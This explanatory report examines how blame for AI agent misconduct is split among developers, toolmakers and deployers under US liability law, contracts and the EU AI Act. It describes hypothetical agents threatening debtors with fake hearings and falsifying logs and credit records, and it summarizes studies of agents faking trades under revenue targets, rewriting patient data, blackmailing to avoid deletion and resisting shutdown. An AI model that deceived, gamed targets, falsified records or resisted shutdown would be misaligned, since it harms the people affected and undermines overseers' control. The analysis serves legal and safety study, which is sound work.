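# Developers, Deploying Firms and the Disputed Causes of AI Misconduct

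## How AI misconduct gets competing explanations

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, sending messages, spending money or writing code, with little human supervision. Companies use agents for customer service, programming, purchasing and debt collection. Sometimes an agent lies, cheats, overcharges a customer or breaks into a system. When this happens, more than one company usually has an explanation, because the company that trained the model is often not the one that deployed it.

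The explanations have different consequences for the companies involved. Responsibility is likely to fall on the company that trained the model if the fault is in the model, and on the company that used it if the fault is in the targets or settings. These companies also hold much of the evidence, so each later section describes one kind of evidence, from controlled experiments to court records and insurers' files, and who produced it.

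### Who controls what

The *developer* trains the model and supplies it to others. Training first teaches a model to imitate patterns in a vast body of human text, including bad habits. Developers then use feedback and reward signals to push it toward answers that seem more helpful, as *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains. Developers also write rules for their customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a policy that prohibits some uses and sets extra requirements for high-risk ones. Its consumer terms forbid using its services "to deceive any person". Those terms do not govern its business customers, but a developer whose model has lied on a customer's behalf will look for a similar clause.

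A *toolmaker* builds a product on another company's model. It writes the system instructions, which the model receives before every conversation, and connects the model to databases, phone lines or payment systems. The *deployer* is the organization that puts the product into use and decides what the agent may access and what counts as success. The *user* makes the request. One firm can fill several roles. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) compares the arrangement with cloud computing, where vendor and customer split security duties by layer of infrastructure. With agents, authority passes through a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers, and no comparable split exists yet.

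In a hypothetical case, a lender rents a collection agent to recover its overdue loans. The toolmaker that supplies the agent built it on a large developer's model and receives a fifth of whatever it recovers instead of a fee. The lender sets a target of 30% of overdue balances a month, which the toolmaker writes into the system instructions next to a line telling the agent to obey the law. The lender gives the agent access to its account files and installs a filter meant to block any message that mentions a court. On Monday a manager at the lender, who is the user here, loads forty accounts and asks the agent to clear them by Friday. The agent writes to one debtor that a court will hear her case on Thursday and that only payment today can stop it. There is no hearing, but she borrows the money from her sister and pays.

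The debtor isn't anyone's user, and her only contract is the loan. The setting is plausible. Futurism, relaying a WIRED report, describes an AI voice agent that pursued a Seattle man over a $266 dispute he had already settled.

### Three diagnoses of one lie

The lender would blame the model, arguing that the lender had told the agent to obey the law, that no employee asked for a threat, and that an honest model would have reported that it was going to miss the target. This diagnosis is *misalignment*, meaning that training left the model disposed to pursue something its developer and user did not intend.

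The developer would answer that the lender and the toolmaker set the agent up to squeeze debtors. They tied payment to recoveries, set a monthly target and left the agent to work out how to meet it. That is a diagnosis of *flawed incentives*, meaning targets, rewards or instructions that make misconduct the obvious way to succeed. Then an engineer finds that someone at the lender switched the court filter from "block" to "log only" during a software update and never switched it back. That supports a diagnosis of *misconfiguration*, a mistake in permissions, network settings or safeguards that lets a system do what it shouldn't be able to do.

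Misalignment is the hardest of these words to pin down. CSIS applies it to any behavior that diverges from what developers or users intended, including a model giving silly advice about getting to a car wash. Under that definition, the lender can make the collector count as misaligned just by insisting that it wanted no lies, which settles the dispute in the lender's favor. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by researchers who investigate models' motives, uses a narrower definition, under which the system must have known that it was violating the user's intent and done so anyway. Harm that it caused without realizing is a mistake. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study with Anthropic employees among its authors, also separate out "harmful compliance", where the model does as the user asked and the request itself is bad. If the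 lender's manager had hinted that a little fear is effective, the developer would call the collector's behavior harmful compliance.

All three diagnoses can be true of the same message. Suppose the agent lies only when it has some readiness to deceive and a target it cannot meet honestly, and the lie reaches the debtor only when the filter is off. Removing any one of these conditions would then prevent her from reading about a hearing. Each party can correctly show that the harm disappears when the other side's contribution is removed, and announce that it has found the cause.

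Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a failure "autonomous behavior" sounds like an explanation but doesn't identify any of the people who designed the training, defined the permissions and authorized the deployment. Their argument is a good reason to reject "the AI did it" as a final answer, but it doesn't help divide responsibility among those people, which is what the companies dispute.

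### Transcripts and diagnostic tests

An investigator would begin with the transcript, which records what the agent received, what reasoning it wrote and what actions it took. The collector's transcript would show whether the agent opened the debtor's file and whether the file held a stale note about a hearing. If the agent opened a file containing such a note, it may have believed the error it passed on. If it wrote that there was no hearing on file but that a date would make the debtor pay, honest confusion is a poor explanation. But Lynch and colleagues treat written reasoning with caution, since it may not reflect what drove the action. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper on the same problem, uses the reasoning to form guesses and then tests them by experiment.

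One way to test an explanation is to run the case again with one thing changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an experiment in which Hopman and colleagues removed a prompt instruction telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it fell from 86% to 18%. Such a rerun requires a saved transcript and a copy of the files, and companies often dispute which of them holds those records. The lender's case would be harder to rerun because a second model would have to play the debtor.

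For the collector, these observations would matter most:

| What the investigator does | Result that helps the lender | Result that helps the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model, drops the recovery target | The agent still invents hearings | The agent tells the truth |
| Keeps the target, swaps in other models | The others tell the truth | The others invent hearings too |
| Adds a sentence forbidding false claims about courts | The agent lies anyway | The lies stop |
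| Reads the training record | The developer's training rewarded persuasion and let false threats pass | The toolmaker had retrained the model to maximize recoveries |

Researchers have run tests similar to the first three. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a team at the Japanese companies Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA had language models run six firms in a simulated coffee trade. When the agents were told only to maximize profit, the team saw no misconduct from any of the eight models it evaluated. It then gave two rival coffee roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target, and warned that they would be replaced if they missed it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra promptly proposed a sham trade to its rival, in which each would sell the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram so that both could book $30,000 of revenue. When a second copy of Astra ran the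 rival firm, the trade went through in all three runs. A developer would welcome this result because it suggests that the deploying firm's instructions led to the misconduct.

The same experiment also offers some support for the lender. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the rival under the same target, the sham trade never happened. Sonnet replied that the revenue would have no economic substance and that it would not take part, "whatever the target". Kimi K3.1 Pro went along with the trade in all three of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in two of three. There were only three runs per pairing, and the rivals mostly had to respond to a proposal, which is an easier test than whether they would come up with one themselves.

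Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave twelve models, since superseded, the same 40 office-like scenarios in which an honest effort could fall short of a performance target. In one, a clinical trial needed 50 eligible patients, but the database held only 30. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory values of 25 other patients so that they would qualify. Across all scenarios, the misconduct rate ranged from zero in 80 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and it was at least 25% for nine of the twelve models.

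Both sides could use those figures in court. The lender would cite Opus 4.7 as evidence that honest models were on the market, while the developer would point to the other eleven and say that anyone who sets such targets knows, or ought to know, what most models do with them. They disagree about what a deployer may reasonably expect of a model, and rerunning the benchmark would not settle that. Li and colleagues say that their benchmark cannot estimate how often incidents happen in real deployments or show what any training method causes.

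Instructions can greatly change how agents behave, but their effect is uneven. In *CoffeeBench*, adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or banned fraud ended the inflated trades, and the agents turned to legitimate methods such as selling below cost. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test in which the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted shutdown. The resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. The finding is convenient for the company, which is no reason to disbelieve it but is a good reason to want independent replication. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that when agents had no mandate to resist, an employee's plea of urgency pushed compliance with a rule toward zero in every model. With what the paper calls an anti-adversarial mandate and no fine for a breach, Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every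 time, while Llama 4 Maverick complied in only 25% of runs. So a lender that left out the necessary instruction was careless, but if a model ignores that instruction when it is included, there is also a problem with the model.

Safeguards are harder to interpret as evidence about causes. Switching the court filter back to "block" would have protected the debtor without showing why the agent wrote the message. In *CoffeeBench*, when the team added an accounting rule that wrote down overpriced stock, sham trades between two Astra agents under a profit target fell from all three runs to one. The agents then began trying to influence the market price that the rule relied on. *EAIR* (2026) tested ten models handling customer compensation under a $40 quarterly cap, with a $20 limit on what an agent could approve alone. Total payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those the breach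 came from several agents making individually permitted payments. The agents could consult the cap but did not reliably apply it to the next payment. Stronger pressure raised the number of these violations from 21 of 30 runs to 26 of 30, but they were already common under mild pressure, so the target alone cannot explain them.

The training record is the hardest evidence for outsiders to obtain, and it can complicate the division between the parties. *Everyone is unique* (2026) presents DebtGPT, a collection agent whose creators trained it to pursue both long-term financial recovery and a good user experience. Nothing suggests that DebtGPT lies, but the case shows that training can build a business target into the model itself. If the toolmaker in the example had trained its agent on recoveries alone, the agent's lying could be both a disposition acquired in training and the product of a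 flawed incentive, and the original developer would have had little to do with either.

Chance complicates all of these tests. Lynch and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 helping a fictional startup founder mislead investors in one run and refusing to send the misleading notice in another run of the same scenario. If an agent lies in 13% of runs, ten reruns will show no lies about a quarter of the time (0.87^10 ≈ 0.25), so a company that sees no lie in ten reruns has only weak evidence that the agent won't lie in that case.

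### What the parties stand to gain or lose

The diagnosis most obviously affects liability. The debtor wants her money back and perhaps damages, and the parties must settle who pays and in what shares. "The model lied without our knowledge" is a weak defense for some deployers. According to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, a US debt collector can be liable for a false statement even if it did not know the statement was false, unless it shows that the error was unintentional and that it had effective procedures to prevent it. A filter left on "log only" would make it hard to show that the procedures were effective.

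Developers also face legal risk. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous agents do, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which drew on Reuters. The company also said it is unsettled whether an agent's acts count as a product, a service or something else. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has rejected talk of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability falls on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody foresaw, which is roughly the lender's case.

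Reputation and regulation influence the diagnosis differently, because they depend on how far the fault extends. A wrong filter setting embarrasses one lender, but a disposition to deceive is present wherever the model runs, so regulators and every other customer will want to know about it. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, that Anthropic's filing lists regulatory intervention and reputational harm among the possible results of failing to keep safety measures in step with its models. According to the filing, a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could also damage the whole industry and bring sweeping rules. A developer may therefore prefer a diagnosis of misconfiguration even when the model is a competitor's. The lender has the opposite interest, because if the model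 is to blame, the lender is also a victim and its regulator has less reason to inspect how it treats debtors.

When a developer runs its own agents, it is also their deployer, so it has no business customer to share the blame with, and its dispute is with whoever was harmed. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a lawsuit that puts OpenAI in this position over attacks by its own agents. It still matters to such a company whether the misconduct is traced to a setting or to the model, because it can correct a setting quickly, while a fault in the model is a defect in the product it sells.

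## What product liability and negligence law pay each side to prove

In a US lawsuit, an explanation of why an AI misbehaved is worth money only if it fits a legal claim. Product liability covers what manufacturers owe people harmed by their products, and negligence covers what people and companies owe those they harm by failing to take reasonable care. Both are mostly state law, so the details vary by state. An argument that the model was flawed usually becomes a product liability claim against the developer, while an argument that somebody used it badly becomes a negligence claim against the deployer.

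The debtor who paid after a false threat about a hearing is a poor example for product liability and negligence law because she lost only money, and US courts generally leave purely financial loss to contract and consumer protection law. Spoiled goods make a simpler example. Suppose a warehouse company puts an AI agent in charge of its refrigeration and gives it a monthly target for cutting electricity use. The agent turns the compressors off at night and logs made-up temperatures. A technician had muted the separate temperature alarm during a repair and forgotten to turn it back on. Medicines worth $10 million, all belonging to one drugmaker, spoil.

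### The claims and their proof

To win on *design defect*, the drugmaker must usually show that the developer could have built the model differently. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that would write these doctrines into federal law, would require proof that "a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. Many states already apply a similar test, while others test whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A rival model that keeps honest logs under the same target helps the drugmaker by proving that honest logging was possible. But it doesn't show what this developer should have changed in training, what the change would have cost, or whether it would have made the model worse at running compressors. The evidence on those points is in the developer's records.

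Some courts ease the problem by letting a jury infer a defect from the accident itself. The bill would allow this if such accidents ordinarily result from a defect and this one did not result "solely" from something else. The muted alarm would not by itself rule out the inference.

A *failure to warn* claim depends on what the developer knew or should have known. If the developer's own tests showed the model falsifying records under pressure and the developer told no one, the drugmaker can argue that a warning would have led the warehouse to keep independent checks. Publishing such results gives the developer a defense to this claim, but it also provides evidence that the risk was foreseeable, which can be used in a design claim.

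The developer's main defenses concern what happened after the sale. A manufacturer is normally liable for *misuse* that it could have foreseen, so the developer would need to show that it could not have foreseen what the warehouse did, which is hard when the warehouse set an electricity target. *Alteration* would be a better defense if the warehouse had retrained the model to maximize savings. The developer could also call the muted alarm a *superseding cause*, meaning an independent later event so unforeseeable that it cuts off liability for the original fault, but people often forget alarms they have muted, which makes the event easier to foresee. California bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously, but according to an unofficial summary of the law, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

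Each publicized incident makes it harder for a defendant to claim it didn't know such a thing could happen. After two models attacked an outside platform, Ryan Calo, who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, said that proving such an event foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

The claim against the warehouse is *negligent deployment*, a failure to use reasonable care in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent. The drugmaker would point to the alarm and to the fact that nobody had checked whether the target was achievable. Jurors can understand both facts without an expert on neural networks, so the developer's account is cheaper to prove than the warehouse's account of training.

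### What ten points of fault are worth

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose damages are $10 million and the jury assigns 40% to the developer, 60% to the warehouse and none to the drugmaker. With *several liability*, each party pays only its own share, so the developer owes $4 million and the warehouse owes $6 million. If an expert persuades the jury to move ten percentage points from the developer to the warehouse, the developer pays $1 million less and the warehouse pays $1 million more.

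Under *joint and several liability*, the drugmaker can collect the whole $10 million from either company. A company that pays more than its share can then sue the other for *contribution*, which is reimbursement of the excess. If both companies are solvent, each ultimately pays the same amount as under several liability.

If the warehouse goes bankrupt, a jointly liable developer pays $10 million whether its share of the fault is 40%, 30% or 10%, but nothing if its share is zero. Its expert therefore has much more reason to argue that the model was not a cause at all than to argue over the size of its share. Under several liability, the drugmaker cannot collect the warehouse's share, so it has the strongest reason to blame the model. Some states make a defendant jointly liable only above a threshold, such as 50% of the fault. With that threshold, reducing the developer's share from 55% to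 45% would reduce what it owes from $10 million to $4.5 million.

| Situation | Developer's final bill at 40% | At 30% | Effect of the ten-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, both solvent | $4 million | $3 million | Warehouse loses what the developer gains |
| Joint liability, both solvent | $4 million | $3 million | Warehouse loses what the developer gains |
| Several liability, warehouse bankrupt | $4 million | $3 million | Drugmaker loses what the developer gains |
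| Joint liability, warehouse bankrupt | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| Several liability, solvent warehouse indemnifies the developer in full | $0 | $0 | None; warehouse pays $10 million |
| Joint liability, warehouse pays the drugmaker and can recover at most $300,000 from the developer | $300,000 | $300,000 | None; warehouse bears $9.7 million |

The last two rows result from the supply contract's indemnity and cap. Because either clause makes the split irrelevant, the companies dispute whether it applies, with $4 million at stake for the indemnity and $3.7 million for the cap.

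An indemnity can give a company a reason to reverse its position. If the warehouse settles early with the drugmaker, and the drugmaker then sues the developer, every ten percentage points of fault the jury assigns to the model add $1 million to a judgment against the developer that the warehouse has promised to pay. The warehouse now needs the jury to find that the model it originally blamed was sound.

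These figures also limit what a favorable expert is worth. If the companies are severally liable and an expert has a one-in-four chance of moving ten points, a company should pay at most $250,000. A simple contest model gives a rough estimate for when both sides hire experts. Suppose 40 points, worth $4 million, are open to argument, and each side wins them in proportion to its share of total spending. A side that spends x million dollars while its opponent spends y million wins 4x/(x + y) million. Each side does best by spending $1 million, a quarter of the stake, and they split the points evenly. They would get the same split if each spent one dollar.

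A developer may have more at stake than one judgment, because other plaintiffs will cite a finding that its AI model is defective. US courts also sometimes bar a losing defendant from contesting the same issue in a later suit. If the stake is $12 million for the developer and $4 million for the warehouse, the same spending model predicts that the developer will spend $2.25 million, the warehouse will spend $750,000, and the developer will win three quarters of the contested points. This spending model is crude because it ignores which side is right and the power of judges to exclude unreliable experts, but it suggests that the developer will spend more to support its diagnosis.

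### What developers' contracts provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* indemnify customers only against claims that their use of the service or its outputs violates intellectual property rights, so the warehouse would get nothing for spoiled medicine under that clause. The customer indemnifies Anthropic against third-party claims related to the customer's "Inputs" or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. Inputs are whatever the customer or its users submit, which would include an electricity target in the system instructions. Read literally, the customer's indemnity could cover many claims over what an agent did when instructed. It does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement, so the warehouse would try to argue that supplying a defective model falls under one of those exceptions.

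The terms also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, but not the indemnities. The warehouse's promise to indemnify Anthropic is therefore unlimited, but a warehouse that had paid $25,000 a month could recover at most $300,000 in a claim over a bad model. The drugmaker did not sign the terms, so the cap does not limit its claim.

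Another clause gives the party that owes the indemnity control of the defense, including strategy and the choice of lawyers. A deployer could therefore run the defense of the developer's model, although the developer can reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing.

OpenAI also limits its promises about outputs to intellectual property, and under its *Service terms* (2026) customers lose that protection if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. For its agents, which it calls "dots", the terms make the user responsible for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". The user must also set clear instructions and limits and provide oversight that fits the task. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the new duties to September 30, 2026. OpenAI can cite these duties as a written standard when arguing that a deployer was careless.

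Sellers who supply product listings to OpenAI get even less, because its *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap its total liability at $1,000 and require merchants to indemnify it. The State of AI wiki cites a March 2025 benchmark by TermScout and Stanford's CodeX in which 88% of AI vendors limited their own liability.

### When two companies can each prevent the harm

Economists usually judge accident law by whether it minimizes the combined cost of accidents and prevention. Suppose in the refrigeration case the developer could spend $200,000 a year on better training and testing, and the warehouse could spend $100,000 on checking logs and alarms.

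| Who takes care | Cost of care | Yearly chance of the $10 million loss | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Developer only | $200,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Warehouse only | $100,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $500,000 |

Both the developer and the warehouse should take care, but a rule that always splits losses in half doesn't give the developer enough reason to. If the warehouse is already careful, the developer would have to spend $200,000 on care to cut the expected loss by $300,000, and its half of that saving would be only $150,000. If the developer always pays for the whole loss, it takes care, but the warehouse has no financial reason to.

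Negligence law works better in theory. If the warehouse is careful and the developer isn't, the developer bears the whole expected loss of $500,000, so it spends the $200,000 on care instead. The warehouse faces a similar choice between an expected loss of $400,000 and spending $100,000 on care. But courts have to be able to tell who was careless. If they catch a careless developer one time in three, carelessness costs it about $167,000 on average, which is cheaper than taking care. The developer takes care only if courts catch carelessness at least 40% of the time.

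AI makes it hard for courts to judge both sides' care accurately, because a deployer that mutes an alarm leaves an obvious trace, but a developer whose model is disposed to falsify logs may not. Courts will then judge deployers' care more accurately than developers', and developers will take less care than deployers will.

Design-defect law also usually judges a product as it was when sold, but a developer can change a hosted model afterward. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* argues that a product that keeps changing has no fixed design to judge. OpenAI's services agreement allows periodic updates and promises notice of those that materially reduce functionality. The agent that the warehouse tested in March may be running on a different model in June, and nobody can properly rerun a June incident unless the developer has kept that version.

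A single model may also serve a thousand warehouses. An extra $200,000 of testing would then cost $200 per warehouse, so the developer can fix a bad disposition in the model far more cheaply than anyone else. But the developer still cannot see which warehouse has muted its alarm. Each warehouse has little reason to pay for a deep investigation of the model when all the others would share the benefit.

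### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, classes of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. They would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if they had used "all possible care". The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that an unintended disposition was outside the design. Because the bill counts financial injury as harm, the lender's debtor could also sue.

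A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it intentionally misused the product contrary to its intended use, or if it made a "substantial modification", a deliberate change that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the product's purpose, function or design. The warehouse seems to have done neither, since developers expect customers to set targets and the technician forgot the alarm. If a solvent developer was also before the court, the judge would have to dismiss the warehouse from the case at its request. The bill would make the developer liable for misalignment but mostly leave flawed incentives and accidental misconfiguration to state negligence law, which it overrides only where the two conflict. A developer would therefore benefit from proving that a deployer's change was deliberate and unexpected, and a deployer from proving that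 it was routine.

If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place. The deployer could then seek indemnification from the developer, but that is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. Where both contributed, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" it caused. That wording is confusing, because joint liability normally means liability for the whole. In the refrigeration case with a bankrupt warehouse, ten percentage points of fault would be worth $1 million if each party owes only its own portion, and nothing if each owes the whole.

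The bill would also void contract terms that "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability. That could invalidate a liability cap of 12 months' fees, but the bill does not expressly address a customer's promise to indemnify the developer.

Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and device litigation, objected that the bill borrows familiar doctrines but changes them in important ways. For example, it has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, in which a unit departs from its intended design. That claim would arguably fit a case in which a developer tried to train an honest model and got a dishonest one.

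The legislation tracker PolicyRisk still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026. In March, a competing discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, had proposed a duty of care for both developers and deployers, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

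Hawley has since proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which covers agents that hack, with the Democrat Chris Murphy. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A plaintiff would therefore have to prove more about what the operator knew than about what the developer knew.

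### Strict developer liability or deployer responsibility

Supporters of strict liability argue that victims have trouble getting the evidence they need. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, writes in a summary of its model state bill that "victims can't prove what they can't see". It adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms with little ability to test or fix a model. The bill would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that victims who can sue only a small, hostile actor will go uncompensated. It proposes strict liability for developers and some deployers for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

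At the Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes the proposal as also covering deployers and applying only to serious injury or death tied to a cyber incident.

Strict liability would not end the argument over causes. Under the AI LEAD Act, the drugmaker would still have to prove a defect, though not carelessness. Even a rule that required no proof of a defect would spare only the victim from that argument, because a developer that had paid damages could still seek contribution from the deployer by proving that the alarm was off.

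The case for holding deployers responsible is that they choose the task, the permissions and the target, often profit from them, and can stop using an agent that worries them. Hawley's own proposal included liability for reckless deployment. In his draft federal statute, Dean Ball objects to state rules on how developers design and train models, but would keep state authority over how people use them, including through ordinary common law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act went further and offered developers protection from many civil suits if they met disclosure requirements, according to a condensed copy of an NBC News report. The argument for deployer responsibility is strong in the case of the muted alarm, but weak when an agent has a hidden disposition that no warehouse could have found by reasonable testing.

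Some scholars would hold the deployer liable as an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*. The victim would then not have to prove whether the target or the training was at fault. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the doctrine makes an employer liable only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and that an AI agent currently has no legal duties to violate. The essay proposes giving agents such duties.

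*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary tort liability with two alternatives. One offers companies immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The other is a no-fault fund that pays victims quickly without deciding who caused the harm. The fund would pay the drugmaker without competing expert testimony. But nobody would have a financial reason to find out why the agent falsified the log, unless the fund charged companies based on what its investigators found.

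## How European Union law divides duties between providers and deployers

American liability law deals with AI misconduct mostly after someone has suffered a loss. In the European Union, a company's role also matters beforehand, because the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives each role its own duties. The Act's closest term for a developer is *provider*. The current text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A toolmaker that sells an agent under its own brand is therefore the agent's provider, while the company whose model runs inside it is the model's provider.

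The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and scoring credit. Debt collection isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably wouldn't cover an AI agent that invents a court hearing while collecting a debt.

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The rules for general-purpose models follow an earlier schedule, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

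### What each role costs

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy and robustness, document how it works and write instructions for use. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* also lists duties to keep logs, register the system, correct faults and complete a conformity assessment, which checks before launch that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out this assessment themselves.

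A deployer has fewer duties. Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. The maximum fine is the same for both roles, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the extra expense of being a provider comes mainly from the compliance work.

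A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. *Article 25*, also in the European Commission's edition, lists three ways this can happen: putting its own name on a high-risk system, making a "substantial modification" to one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system.

### A bank that fine-tunes a model

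Suppose that, once the high-risk duties apply, a bank fine-tunes a general-purpose model by training it further on ten years of the bank's own loan files. The bank uses the resulting system to decide consumer loan applications and instructs it to keep expected defaults below 2%. The system begins refusing applicants with foreign surnames far more often than others with the same income and debts. To justify the refusals, it adds false records of missed payments to their files.

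If the bank bought only the model, it has built a credit system and put it into service for its own use, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer. The developer is the provider of the general-purpose model. Fine-tuning that model is unlikely to make the bank its provider too, because European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the indicative threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

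The classification is harder if the bank bought a finished credit-scoring product from a toolmaker and fine-tuned it. The toolmaker starts out as the provider but stops being one if the bank made a substantial modification, meaning a change that the toolmaker did not foresee in its conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A toolmaker that invited customers to train the product on their own loan files presumably foresaw the change. If the toolmaker did not foresee it, someone has to determine whether the fine-tuning caused a change in the system's compliance.

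An investigator could run the same applications through the product before and after fine-tuning. If the original product also invents missed payments, the bank has a good argument that it is still only a deployer. If only the fine-tuned version does, the toolmaker can argue that the bank is now the provider. Both companies would want to choose the applications used in the test, since the choice could affect the result.

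| What the bank did | Provider of the credit system | What the bank owes | What its supplier owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built the system on a developer's general model | Bank | Provider and deployer duties | Duties for general-purpose models, and a written agreement on information and technical access |
| Turned a general assistant into a credit system | Bank | Provider and deployer duties | Known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had ruled out high-risk uses |
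| Fine-tuned a credit product as the toolmaker planned | Toolmaker | Deployer duties | Provider duties, including the investigation |
| Fine-tuned it in an unplanned way that affected compliance | Bank | Provider and deployer duties | Documentation, known failure modes and access for testing |
| Put its own name on the product | Bank | Provider and deployer duties, unless a contract allocates them otherwise | Documentation, known failure modes and access for testing |

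In every row, the bank would also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that duty starts on December 2, 2027, for deployers subject to it.

The 2% default target barely affects the classification because it is an ordinary setting. Even if it caused the false entries, a toolmaker that was the provider would remain the provider and would have to investigate them. Conversely, a bank that built its own system must answer to the regulator for it, even if the model's tendency to invent reasons came entirely from the developer's training.

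A bank in that position needs information from its supplier. Since the Digital Omnibus, Article 25 expressly requires the original provider to tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and to give it targeted access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use can deprive the bank of the evidence it would need. A separate paragraph, which has no such exception, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on information and technical access. But it leaves the details to negotiation, and a small bank may have little influence over a large developer.

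The Act's roles also fit some supply chains badly. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, but the Act has no role called fine-tuner. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (CERRE, 2026) describes real chains as often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

### Who investigates a serious incident

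A deployer that identifies a "serious incident" must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. A serious incident is an AI system malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The European Commission's edition of *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and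 take corrective action.

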